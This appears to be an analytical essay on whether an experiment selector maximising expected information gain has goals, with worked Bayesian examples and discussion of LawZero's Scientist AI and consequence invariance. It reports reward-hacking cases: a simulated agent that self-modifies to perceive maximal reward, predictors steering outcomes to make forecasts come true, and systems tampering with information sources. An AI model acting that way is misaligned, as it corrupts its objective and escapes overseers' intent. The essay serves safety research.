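# Is an objective defined over a system's own beliefs a goal about the world?

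## What information gain measures, and three meanings of "a goal about the world"

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics for choosing which experiments to run. Experimenters work out what each possible test might show under each theory still under consideration, and pick the test they expect to learn the most from. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) lists successful uses in psychology, physics, neuroscience and engineering, among other fields. Experimenters usually compare tests by expected information gain. The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this measure in 1956 and applied it to problems where the object of an experiment is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

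A program can also use expected information gain to choose its own experiments. It then has an objective, in the sense that it ranks its options by a quantity and favours those that score high. But the program calculates that quantity from its own probabilities, and no term in it refers to things like full warehouses or won games. Does such a program have a goal about the world?

The question matters for "Scientist AI", a proposal from LawZero, the AI safety organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio. The proposal centres on a predictor that assigns probabilities to statements and, its designers say, has no goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the predictor would average over both and seek no experiment to separate them. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and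 colleagues, 2025) pairs the predictor with an experiment selector, which is more likely to sample experiments with higher information gain. It adds that designers must guard against a system that tampers with "the sources of information gain". The safety guarantees in a later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), do not cover this pairing. They apply only to the predictor itself, and the paper notes that people could still use the predictor as part of an agentic system.

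### Prior, posterior and entropy

Suppose theories A and B both explain some phenomenon, and nothing known so far favours either. A system's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before an experiment, which here is 0.5 for each theory. Its posterior is the set it assigns after taking the result into account.

Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior. It multiplies each theory's prior by the probability of the observed result under that theory, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. Experiment 1 comes out positive with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. After a positive result, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for B. Dividing both by their sum gives a posterior of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and a negative result would give the reverse. Experiment 2 comes out positive with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B, so it moves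 the probability of A only to 0.6 or 0.4.

How much better is a posterior of 0.9 and 0.1 than an even split? Entropy, which Claude Shannon developed for the theory of communication, puts a number on the uncertainty in a set of probabilities:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits. An even split between two theories has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and certainty has an entropy of 0. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a split of 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.97.

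The information gain from a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the calculation averages over the possible results, giving each the weight that the system's own predictions give it:

EIG(e) = H(T) − Σ P(y | e) · H(T | y, e)

Here e is the experiment, the sum runs over its possible results y, and T is the target variable, which the beliefs are about. In the example, T is the identity of the true theory. The table adds a coin toss, which has nothing to do with either theory.

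| | Chance of positive if A | Chance of positive if B | Probability of A after positive | Probability of A after negative | Average entropy left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Experiment 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

Experiment 1 is worth about eighteen times as much as experiment 2, although its chances are only moderately more lopsided.

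The same quantity has a second form, the mutual information between the theory and the result:

EIG(e) = H(Y | e) − H(Y | T, e)

In its second form, information gain is the present uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which theory was true. In experiment 1 the two results are equally likely, so the present uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew the true theory would give the results probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves 0.47 bits, and the difference is again 0.53. The two forms always agree because mutual information is symmetric, but as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out, they have different interpretations. The second form shows that a good experiment needs a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the true theory. A coin toss doesn't qualify, because even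 that person would find it hard to predict. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) states that, in general, the expected gain is never negative and is zero only when the result and the target are independent.

If the system repeats experiment 1 after a positive result, the posterior of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes the new prior, and the same experiment on the same apparatus has an expected information gain of only 0.21 bits. The gain has fallen by more than half because the system's beliefs have changed. Gains from successive runs add up, so the two runs have a total expected gain of 0.74 bits. No series of experiments can yield more on average than the 1 bit of uncertainty that the system started with.

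The second run also shows that a single result can leave a system less certain. If it comes out positive, the probability of A rises to about 0.99. If it comes out negative, the two results cancel, the posterior returns to an even split, and entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, a loss of 0.53 bits of information when gain is measured as a reduction in entropy. Another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, tracks how far a result has moved the beliefs in any direction, and it counts the same negative result as a gain of 0.74 bits. Averaged over both possible results, each measure gives 0.21 bits. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) states this equality in general form. A system that only ranks experiments in advance will therefore behave identically under either measure. A system that receives a score after each result might not, since a return to doubt would lower its score under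 the first measure and raise it under the second.

Every figure so far comes from the system's model of the experiment. Rainforth and colleagues observe that the calculation needs only some process for simulating pairs of target values and results. They also caution that the method works only as well as the model matches the process that generates the data. Suppose the instrument in experiment 1 has failed and now gives positive and negative readings at random, while the model still uses the old probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The expected information gain is still 0.53 bits. Either reading raises the system's confidence in one of the theories to 0.9, even though the reading carries no information about which theory is true.

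The designer chooses the target variable, which can be almost anything, such as a real-world quantity, a parameter in a model, a future prediction, or the setting at which some process works best. Textbook examples tend to use fixed targets, such as a law of nature. The formula works equally well for tomorrow's room temperature, which a system connected to the heating could change. The standard set-up usually excludes this possibility by assuming that the prior is independent of the chosen design, which means that choosing an experiment does not alter the thing under study.

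### Objectives computed from states, observations and beliefs

The value of an outcome-directed objective depends on the state of the world. A reward for a full warehouse depends on how many goods are in the warehouse, whatever anyone believes. Such an objective differs from one used in experimental design even when both choose among the same tests. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) distinguishes searching for the input that maximises some function from selecting the inputs that reveal the most about a quantity of interest. A chemist seeking the highest yield would run the reactor close to the temperature that looks best, while a chemist seeking information would run it wherever the rival theories disagree, even if the yield there is poor.

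Other objectives take their value from observations. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, the reward often reaches the system as one more signal alongside its sensor readings. Such a reward differs slightly from a reward for a state of the world, and *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a small simulation in which the two would lead to different behavior. A reward-seeking agent searches a grid for a tile that dispenses reward. The grid also holds a tile where the agent can modify itself so that everything it perceives afterwards registers as maximal reward. Once that tile comes within the agent's planning horizon of six steps, the agent abandons the search and heads straight for it. An objective that counted actual visits to the dispenser would have given the agent no reason to do this.

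Curiosity can be built on observations too, by paying an agent for percepts that were improbable on its own predictions. This is a borderline case, since the agent's probabilities enter the score, but they are probabilities of observations and not of theories. In another of Aslanides's experiments, two agents of this type met a source of random noise, got stuck on it and stopped exploring. An agent that maximised information gain explored normally. The coin toss in the table explains the difference. Its result carries 1 bit of unpredictability, exactly as much as the result of experiment 1, so an objective that rewards unpredictable observations cannot tell the two apart. (Where every available experiment is equally noisy, the two objectives do agree, as the second form of the formula implies. Statisticians then use the simpler one under the name of maximum entropy sampling.)

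Expected information gain is a belief-directed objective. An observation contributes to it only through the posterior it would produce. In ordinary decision theory, a decision-maker supplies a utility function, which might count money or years of healthy life. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts Lindley's suggestion that someone whose only aim is to learn should use the information in the final posterior (its negative entropy) as the utility, which then measures a state of belief instead of money or health.

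In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) note that most approaches to building an agent have three steps. An inference step updates the agent's knowledge of what its actions would lead to, an evaluation step scores those consequences with an objective function, and a selection step chooses an action based on the scores. Biehl and colleagues show that one can replace the objective in the evaluation step without changing the inference step. They treat knowledge seeking as one of several "intrinsic motivations", objectives that researchers use when the environment supplies no reward and nobody has specified a goal. In these terms, a bare predictor only carries out inference. Adding an experiment selector adds evaluation and selection, so a conclusion about the predictor does not carry over to the combined system.

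The distinctions between these kinds of objective are not entirely sharp. Forecasting accuracy, for instance, depends on both the forecast and the event. Expected information gain equals the expected improvement in a certain score on guesses. In *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argued that the distinction between measures of information that use only probabilities and those that also use a utility function is less sharp than it first seems.

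### Input, preference and incentive

The phrase "a goal about the world" conflates three questions about an objective: what it takes as input, whether it expresses a preference among the ways the world might turn out, and whether it creates an incentive to act on the world.

The question of input is the easiest because the answer follows from the formula. An experiment selector given the same probabilities in two very different worlds will rank experiments the same way in both, as the case of the failed instrument shows. In this sense its objective is not about the world. The selector differs from a robot that fills a warehouse in what it averages over its uncertainty. Both have to plan with probabilities, but the robot averages the number of goods on shelves, while the selector averages the sharpness of its own later beliefs.

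Bengio and colleagues (2025) define an agent as goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, has no preference on this definition if its training simply fits it to the observed data, but it acquires one if its designers artificially give one category double weight. If the labels A and B are exchanged, experiment 1 is still worth 0.53 bits, so the selector favours neither theory. It does not favour positive results over negative ones either. However, the objective does distinguish between a world with a working instrument, where experiment 1 offers 0.53 bits, and a world in which the system knows the instrument is broken, where it offers none. The main views disagree partly over whether this asymmetry amounts to a preference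 about the world or only to a fact about what can be learned in it.

A system's incentives depend on its objective, its available actions and the number of steps over which it adds up its score. Suppose the system knows that the instrument for experiment 1 is broken. If it can only choose from a fixed list of experiments, it will choose experiment 2, which scores 0.03 bits. If the list also includes repairing the instrument and then running experiment 1, it will choose that option, which scores 0.53 bits (ignoring the cost of the repair). The formula is the same, and the system still has no preference about which theory is true, but it now has an instrumental incentive, a reason to influence something only because doing so raises the value of its objective. Adaptive experiments commonly maximise the gain from the next experiment alone. A system that does this assigns no value to a repair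 that takes up its own step and increases the gain only later.

An objective that concerns only the quality of predictions can also create an incentive to interfere with the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that an AI which maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants only to predict the result correctly, and who can forecast a defeat and then throw the match. The footballer has a reason to interfere even without caring whether Brazil wins or loses.

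The reverse combination is also possible. An objective could assign a higher score to states of the world in which a coin tossed yesterday landed heads. But nothing a system does today can change how the coin landed, so the objective gives the system no reason to act.

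## The view that seeking information expresses no preference about outcomes

On one view, an experiment selector seeks information without preferring any particular finding, just as a surveyor can measure a hill without wanting it to be high or low. The selector would therefore lack the kind of goal that makes AI agents dangerous.

The view starts from Bengio and colleagues' 2025 account of agency. They divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), intelligence and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. They think a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most of the ways people could lose control of an AI. Their Scientist AI would have high intelligence, few affordances and no goal-directedness.

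### Preferences as arbitrary choices

Bengio and colleagues hold that a goal breaks a symmetry between outcomes, and that having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between it and its negation. A programmer could make a chess program try to lose by changing a sign in its code, and no fact about chess would show that this was an error.

The contrast between a plain classifier and a double-weighted one shows where the designers' choice comes in. The plain classifier's training score, the log likelihood, is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct labels. Suppose the classifier sees 100 scans that look alike to it, and 30 of them show a tumour. It gets the best score by giving each scan a tumour probability of 0.3, the frequency in the data. If the designers count every tumour twice, the best answer rises to 60/130, or 0.46. If they count every healthy scan twice,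 it falls to 30/170, or 0.18. The 0.3 follows from the data alone, whereas the other two figures also depend on which scans the designers chose to count twice.

Expected information gain resembles the plain score more than the weighted one, because it has no term that a designer could change to make an experiment selector favour theory B over theory A. However, unlike a classifier, which only reports probabilities, an experiment selector has to recommend an experiment.

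### How the proposed generator would choose experiments

The 2025 paper offers its experiment selector, which it calls an experiment generator, as a way to do science without training agents by reinforcement learning. The Scientist AI would hold a posterior over the theories that might explain the existing data. The generator would propose experiments to distinguish between those theories, humans would run or simulate them, and the results would be added to the data for the next round.

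Nobody can list every possible experiment and calculate its information gain, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the gain from a description of the experiment. They would produce its training examples by simulation, in three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator samples a candidate experiment.
2. The Scientist AI samples a theory relevant to that experiment from its posterior.
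3. The Scientist AI samples a result, assuming that the theory is correct and that someone has run the experiment.

The system then divides the probability of the sampled result under the sampled theory by the result's overall probability, and takes the logarithm. In experiment 1, which is positive with probability 0.9 under theory A and 0.1 under theory B, sampling theory A and a positive result gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits. Sampling A and a negative result gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. Under A, the positive result is nine times as likely as the negative one, so the average is 0.53 bits. By symmetry, the average is the same under B, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. A network that sees only the description of the experiment, and learns by minimising its squared error, will converge to this average.

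The estimated gain then serves as the reward for training the generator. The paper proposes a generative flow network, a type of model that learns to produce objects with probability proportional to their reward. If experiments 1 and 2 were the only options, with gains of 0.53 and 0.03 bits, a generator that followed this rule exactly would propose experiment 1 about 95% of the time and experiment 2 about 5%. It would never propose a coin toss, which has no gain.

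Some features of this design limit what the generator could do. Its training examples come from simulation, so it is never rewarded for how its chosen experiments turn out in a laboratory. It also spreads its proposals over many good experiments instead of always proposing the best one, and people decide whether to carry them out. But the paper calls the estimated gain a reward, and training pushes the generator towards experiments that score well. Any argument for a difference in kind must therefore depend on what the reward measures.

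### No experiment favours an answer in advance

Suppose a system wanted to become confident in theory A, whether or not A is true. Could it choose experiments with that aim in mind? A short calculation shows that it can't, provided that it updates by Bayes' rule and expects results in line with its own probabilities. Its expected posterior for A is the posterior after each possible result, averaged using the probability of each result:

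Σ P(y | e) · P(A | y, e) = Σ P(A, y | e) = P(A | e) = P(A)

The first step multiplies the probability of each result by the probability of A given that result, which gives the probability of both. Summing over all the results gives the probability of A. The final step assumes that running the experiment does not make A more or less likely.

Experiment 1 moves the probability of A from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, so the average is still 0.5. If the system gets a positive result and runs the experiment again, the probability of A will rise to 0.988 with probability 0.82 or fall to 0.5 with probability 0.18. The average is then 0.9, the same as before the second run.

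The system also can't raise its expected probability of A by choosing when to stop. Suppose it plans to repeat experiment 1 until positive results outnumber negative ones by two, and then to collect no more evidence. When it stops, the probability of A is 81/82, or about 0.99. If A is true, the system is certain to reach that point eventually. If B is true, the chance is only 1 in 81. Since each theory starts at 0.5, the plan succeeds with a probability of 0.506. In the other cases, evidence against A keeps accumulating and the probability of A approaches zero, so the average across all cases is still 0.5.

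An outsider who already knows that A is true will expect experiment 1 to raise the system's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.82 on average, and could choose experiments for that purpose. The system cannot do this because it does not know whether A is true.

The same identity shows how much seeking information gain differs from wanting to believe something. If a system's score were its final probability of A, that score would average 0.5 after experiment 1, experiment 2 or a coin toss, so the system would have no reason to prefer any of them. Information gain differs across the three because it increases as the probability moves away from 0.5 in either direction.

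Renaming the results doesn't change the expected information gain either, as long as no two results end up with the same name. The formula adds up one term for each possible result, so renaming them only changes the order of the terms. An ordinary reward can depend on the names. In the second run of experiment 1, a system that earned one point for a positive result would expect 0.82 points, but it would expect 0.18 if someone rewired the display to swap "positive" and "negative". The expected information gain is 0.21 bits with either display.

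This neutrality extends to harmful outcomes. If one experiment ends in either a blue or a green solution, and another ends in either a blue solution or an explosion, the formula gives both the same score whenever their probabilities match. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a separate guardrail that would use the Scientist AI's own predictions of harm to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments.

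### Consequence invariance

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues developed the idea of symmetry into a mathematical condition called consequence invariance. They want a predictor that has no preference about what its predictions cause. Informally, the condition requires that training not reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers, whether through the score, the updates, or the choice among saved versions.

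The formal version involves shuffling the future. Consider all the ways the world's history might go, each with its prior probability. A consequence shuffle exchanges these histories for one another, subject to two restrictions. It leaves the past as it is, and it replaces every event with one that has the same prior probability. If someone is going to toss a fair coin tomorrow, for example, one shuffle exchanges every history in which it lands heads with a matching history in which it lands tails. Let σ stand for a shuffle, and let Q(y | x) be the probability that the predictor gives to statement y in context x. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

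Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle σ and every question it can take in both forms. A training objective is consequence-invariant if it always gives a predictor and its shuffled counterpart the same score. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to make a given update to a predictor as to make the shuffled update to the shuffled predictor.

The paper proves that the true posterior has this property. The data lie in the past, so a shuffle leaves them unchanged. The posterior probability of a statement is a ratio of two prior probabilities, each for an event combined with the data, and a shuffle preserves both. Other predictors have the property too, including a useless one that answers every question with the same number. A network at the start of training almost certainly lacks it, because its errors will be lopsided. The paper therefore requires the training objective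 and process to be invariant, but not the predictor at every stage.

An example in the paper shows what the condition rules out. A marker stands on a number line and moves one place left or right at each step. Before each move, the predictor announces a probability that the marker will go right. Any figure it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability (an extreme case of performative prediction), so accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast to give. The predictor could bring the marker to 10 and keep it nearby, without ever making an inaccurate forecast, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right.

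Consequence invariance rules this out. Exchanging left and right throughout the future is a valid shuffle, so the probability of a move to the right from 5 must equal the probability of a move to the left from −5. The forecasts of a rightward move at those two positions must therefore add up to 1. Under the steering rule, both forecasts are 3/4, so they add up to 1.5.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits to the example. The condition does not prevent steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. A predictor that announces 3/4 at −5 and 1/4 at 5 satisfies the condition and still pulls the marker to the centre. More generally, the strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles map an event to distinct alternatives that the predictor's language can express, which the paper does not analyse. The mirror symmetry also depends on the modelling choice of a prior that treats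 all the forecasts the predictor might announce as equally likely.

The same arithmetic allows a third rule, which the paper does not discuss. A predictor could announce 3/4 to the right of zero, 1/4 to the left, and 1/2 at zero. This rule tends to drive the marker away from zero in whichever direction it first moves. The rule is neutral between left and right, but it has a large effect on where the marker ends up.

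### Whether the condition covers an experiment selector

The 2026 paper defines consequence invariance for predictors and their training, but proves nothing about components that choose experiments. Whether the condition extends to them has to be inferred from the definitions.

Part of the argument applies to a selector that works from the true posterior. It calculates every score from probabilities that no shuffle can change, so if a shuffle turns one experiment and its results into another and its results, the two must score the same. Such a selector would therefore have no preference between two laboratories with identical equipment and identical prospects.

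Most of the comparisons a selector makes are not of this kind. Relabelling preserves probabilities, so it cannot turn experiment 1 into a coin toss, whose probabilities are different. Consequence invariance therefore does not constrain the selector's preference for experiment 1, and a selector that is neutral among answers can still prefer some experiments to others.

A defender of the view can reply that the 2025 definition applies only "all else being equal", and that experiment 1 and the coin toss are not symmetric because they differ in how much they can teach. This is a good reply when the system scores one experiment at a time from a fixed list. It is less convincing when the objective counts everything the system will learn over a longer period. Suppose a fair coin will decide tomorrow whether a laboratory repairs the instrument for experiment 1, and no other experiment is available.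 The prior treats heads and tails alike, and the paper explicitly includes the inversion of future coin tosses among its shuffles. A consequence-invariant predictor gives each a probability of 0.5. But a system that adds up its expected information gain over the week expects 0.53 bits after heads and none after tails. It therefore ranks the future with heads above the one with tails, although the prior treats them as equivalent, and this is very close to what the 2025 paper means by having a goal.

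The training objective in the 2026 paper differs from information gain, which helps explain this. It measures how far the predictor's answers are from the posterior that a fixed dataset supports, and its best value is zero, when the two match. Suppose the data favour neither A nor B, and the predictor gives each a probability of 0.5. Its score on that question is already perfect, so the objective gives it no reason to run experiment 1. An information seeker with the same beliefs still has one bit of uncertainty, and can expect to remove 0.53 bits of it by running the experiment.

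In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues allow the wider system to gather information by searching, querying databases and running simulations. Code around the predictor, which people can inspect, directs these operations. If a learned component selects them, they want its success measured by improvement in the training objective, not by its effect on the world. Such a component would look for operations that help the predictor compute a posterior more accurately, which is a narrower aim than seeking experiments that would change the posterior. The paper leaves the design of an agent with such tools to other work.

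LawZero also gives a minimal definition of "care", under which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if they influence those outputs in some way. By this definition the predictor doesn't care about any consequences, but an experiment selector cares about one, since it recommends an experiment because of the result's likely effect on the system's beliefs.

### From rating experiments to choosing them

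LawZero's overview of March 2026 seems to exclude experiment selection. Fornasiere and colleagues write in a footnote that the Scientist AI has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and that users have no way to give it one. They add in the main text that the system does not perform experiments or desire any understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. The generator in the overview produces hypotheses and arguments for a neutral estimator to judge. The generator in the 2025 paper, by contrast, would favour experiment 1 when two theories fit the data equally well, because the result would help to separate them.

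The footnote plausibly describes the predictor alone, but not the predictor combined with the 2025 generator. Its claim about users is hard to accept even without the generator. A user who can ask for the probability of A, and for the probability of a positive result under A and under B, can calculate the 0.53 bits by hand. A short program could do the same for thousands of experiments and send the best ones to an automated laboratory. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting public users ask only factual questions, and none about the behaviour of agents. Questions about instruments and chemicals would usually satisfy both rules.

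A critic of the 2025 paper has made a more general objection. Suppose a network learns to classify chess moves by quality. It has no preference under the paper's definition, because it is a classifier trained to fit its data. But if someone plays whichever move it rates highest, the result is a chess player, even though the network hasn't changed. Similarly, the information gain estimator only rates experiments until someone starts running the ones it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues accept a similar point about language models. They say that a model trained only on the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but that a surrounding program can use it in a goal-directed way by including a goal in the input at every step.

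The objection is right that looking at the network alone is not enough. But rating experiments still differs from trying to get them run. If a laboratory always ran the second experiment on the list, an agent that wanted experiment 1 to go ahead would put it second. The estimator would still put it first, because the figure of 0.53 bits doesn't depend on whether anyone runs the experiment. Similarly, the chess classifier wouldn't adjust its ratings for a player who always picks the second-best move.

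The 2025 generator should behave like the estimator here, because it learns from simulated results and nothing in its training depends on what the laboratory does with its proposals. If designers instead rewarded a generator for the information the laboratory actually obtained, it would earn more reward by putting experiment 1 in second place, and training would push it towards doing so.

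## The view that an information objective is an ordinary reward in another form

A doctor whose pay depends only on correct diagnoses will order informative tests without any separate wish to learn. With the right pay scheme, the doctor would order exactly the tests that maximise expected information gain. On a rival view, this shows that an information objective is a reward for correct guesses, described differently, and that an experiment selector is the same kind of system as other reward-seeking systems.

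### Straight lines and curves

A belief-directed objective is not alone in depending on the system's own probabilities. A warehouse robot that cannot see all the shelves plans with its expected reward, which depends on them too. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, set this out for the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it only partly observes. The agent holds a belief b, which gives a probability to each state s that the world might be in. The expected reward of an action a is then

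ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a)

Every ordinary reward therefore becomes a function of the belief once an uncertain agent plans with it.

The functions differ in shape, however. Let p be the probability of theory A, and suppose that a system receives 10 points if A is true and 4 if B is true, whatever it does. Its expected reward is 4 + 6p, a straight line. Learning cannot raise it on average, because no experiment changes the average of p. Negative entropy is convex, which means that its graph lies below the straight line joining any two of its points. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and −1 when p is 0.5. Experiment 1 moves p from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, where negative entropy is −0.47, so it raises negative entropy by 0.53 on average. No experiment can lower negative entropy on average, because the function is convex.

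Convex functions are also common in ordinary decisions, because they arise whenever an agent can choose what to do after seeing the evidence. Suppose the system earns one point for guessing the true theory. Guessing A has an expected score of p and guessing B has an expected score of 1 − p. Plotted against p, each is a straight line. The system can pick the better guess, so the value of its belief is the higher of the two lines at each point, which makes a V. Experiment 1 raises this value from 0.5 to 0.9, experiment 2 raises it to 0.6, and a coin toss leaves it at 0.5.

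### The logarithmic score

The V becomes the entropy curve if the system makes a more detailed guess, reporting a probability for each theory, and is rewarded with the logarithmic score. When someone reveals the truth, the system receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true theory. This reward has no lower limit, and its maximum is 0, which the system receives if it was completely confident in the true theory.

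A system with belief b that reports q expects a score of Σ b(t) log₂ q(t). If it believes A with probability 0.9 and reports 0.9, it expects −0.47. If it reports 0.99, it expects −0.68, because the small chance of being wrong now carries a much larger penalty. If it reports 0.5, it expects −1. In general, a report that differs from the belief lowers the expected score by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is never negative. The best report is therefore the belief itself, and the expected score is

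Σ b(t) log₂ b(t) = −H(b)

The identity with information gain follows directly. Before an experiment, the system expects a score of −H(T). If it can wait for the result before reporting, it expects −Σ P(y | e) · H(T | y, e). The improvement is

H(T) − Σ P(y | e) · H(T | y, e) = EIG(e)

In the two-theory example, the score before experiment 1 is −1. Afterwards it is −0.15 with probability 0.9 and −3.32 with probability 0.1, an average of −0.47.

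The link also holds for individual results. If A is true and experiment 1 comes out positive, the score improves by log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5, which is the same 0.85 bits that the experiment generator would receive as a training example. The two match because, by Bayes' rule, the probability of a result under a theory divided by the result's overall probability equals the theory's posterior divided by its prior. The generator's training examples are therefore improvements in a logarithmic score, calculated using a theory sampled from the system's own posterior instead of the true theory.

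### Which measures have a decision behind them

DeGroot observed that every suitably regular convex function of belief gives the best achievable expected utility in some decision problem. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (2019), Frankel and Kamenica develop this point for a finite number of possible states. They define the cost of uncertainty in a decision problem as the expected payoff of someone who will learn the true state before acting, minus the expected payoff of someone who must act on present beliefs. They state that a measure of uncertainty is the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem exactly when it is zero at certainty and concave (the mirror image of convex). Entropy meets both conditions, and its decision problem is to report probabilities and be rewarded by the logarithmic score.

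Other scores also meet the conditions, but they assign different values to experiments. The table includes the Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the truth.

| Reward for a guess | Expected reward with no experiment | Gain from experiment 1 | Gain from experiment 2 | Gain from repeating experiment 1 after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
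| One point if right | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Brier score | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Logarithmic score (bits) | −1 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The last column has a zero because a second positive result would only confirm the guess, while a negative one would leave the system at even odds, where guessing A is still as good as guessing B. Repeating the test therefore wouldn't be expected to earn more points for a system scored only on right answers, although it would provide an expected 0.21 bits of information.

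Entropy requires an unusual reward because, as Frankel and Kamenica note, no utility function with only finite values has it as its cost of uncertainty. The logarithmic score meets this requirement because it is minus infinity for a report that gave the truth zero probability.

Entropy also arises from decision problems other than the logarithmic score. Frankel and Kamenica give one made up of two-way choices, which one can picture as choices about whether to buy a ticket. A ticket costs r and pays 1 if theory A is true, so it is worth buying when p is above r. If the system can buy tickets at every price between 0 and 1, and the number on offer at each price is proportional to 1/(r(1 − r)), then the total it expects to lose by not knowing whether A is true is exactly the entropy. Most of the tickets are priced near 0 or 1, where a small change in an already confident belief can alter a purchase.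 A third decision problem asks for a code that describes the true state in as few symbols as possible on average. A system that selects experiments to reduce entropy could therefore be solving any of these problems, and its choice of experiments wouldn't show which.

Some objectives defined over beliefs don't correspond to any decision problem. Suppose a system's score after each result is the distance that p has moved. Its expected total is 0.436 if it runs experiment 1 and then experiment 2, and 0.484 if it runs them in the opposite order, although the evidence is the same either way. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the value of information in a decision problem never depends on order in this way, and that no metric can represent that value. This score therefore gives the system a reason to run experiment 2, the weaker one, first, which no reward for good decisions could give it. So the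 rival view holds for information gain, but not for every objective computed from beliefs.

The general theorem also needs a correction. *On Concave Functions over Lotteries* (Corrao, Fudenberg and Levine, 2023) constructs a continuous, concave function over three outcomes that no decision problem reproduces if a best act must exist at every belief. The paper shows that a weaker version of the theorem still holds, in which some beliefs have no best act, only a series of acts that come ever closer to the ideal. The correction doesn't affect entropy, because under the logarithmic score the honest report is a best act at every belief.

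### Rewards for knowledge over many steps

A surveillance robot must repeatedly choose where to look while the people it tracks keep moving. Araya-López and colleagues argue that ordinary POMDP rewards suit such tasks badly. A robot that has searched every room but one knows where a hidden object is without having seen it, but a reward that depends on the current state and action cannot reflect that knowledge. In *From Reactive to Active Sensing*, a survey of the field, Veiga and Renoux (2023) likewise describe the inability to reward an agent for its knowledge as a limitation of the traditional models.

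Araya-López and colleagues therefore let the reward be any function of the belief. They prove that if this function is convex, the value of a belief over any number of steps is also convex. They then consider an objection close to the rival view, that information is always a means to an end, so a well-posed problem should always use an ordinary reward. They reply on practical grounds that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use, for instance when nobody knows in advance what a patrol will find or how people should respond.

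Satsangi, Whiteson and Spaan (2015), in *An Analysis of Piecewise-Linear and Convex Value Functions for Active Perception POMDPs*, show that an ordinary reward can express an information objective if the agent's actions include predictions. At each step, the agent makes a prediction as well as choosing a sensor or a movement. The prediction changes nothing in the world, but it earns a reward that depends on the true state.

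Their proof applies to belief rewards whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. Each piece assigns a value to every state, so one can turn it into a prediction whose reward in each state is that value. An agent that always picks the prediction with the highest expected reward then has an expected reward equal to the belief reward at every belief. The sensors, movements and belief updates are the same in both versions, so the equality holds over any number of steps. A later article, *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020), points out that the equivalence also holds when the agent's actions change the state it is trying to predict.

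Negative entropy forms a smooth curve, so it satisfies the theorem's condition only approximately. The usual remedy is to replace the curve with some of its tangents, straight lines that each touch it at one point. In a two-state example, Satsangi and colleagues use the tangents at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The matching predictions are rewarded with −0.35 when right and −1.21 when wrong, roughly the natural logarithms of 0.7 and 0.3. Each tangent therefore corresponds to one possible report under the logarithmic score, and using only a few tangents limits the system to a few reports.

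A short menu of reports can distort the choice of experiments. If the system may report only 0.3 or 0.7, experiment 1 is worth 0.49 bits, close to the true 0.53, but experiment 2 is worth 0.12 instead of 0.03. Adding 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to the menu makes both figures exact, because the system can then report every belief it might reach. Covering all possible beliefs would take infinitely many reports. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the tangents become denser and stays bounded over many steps if the agent discounts later rewards.

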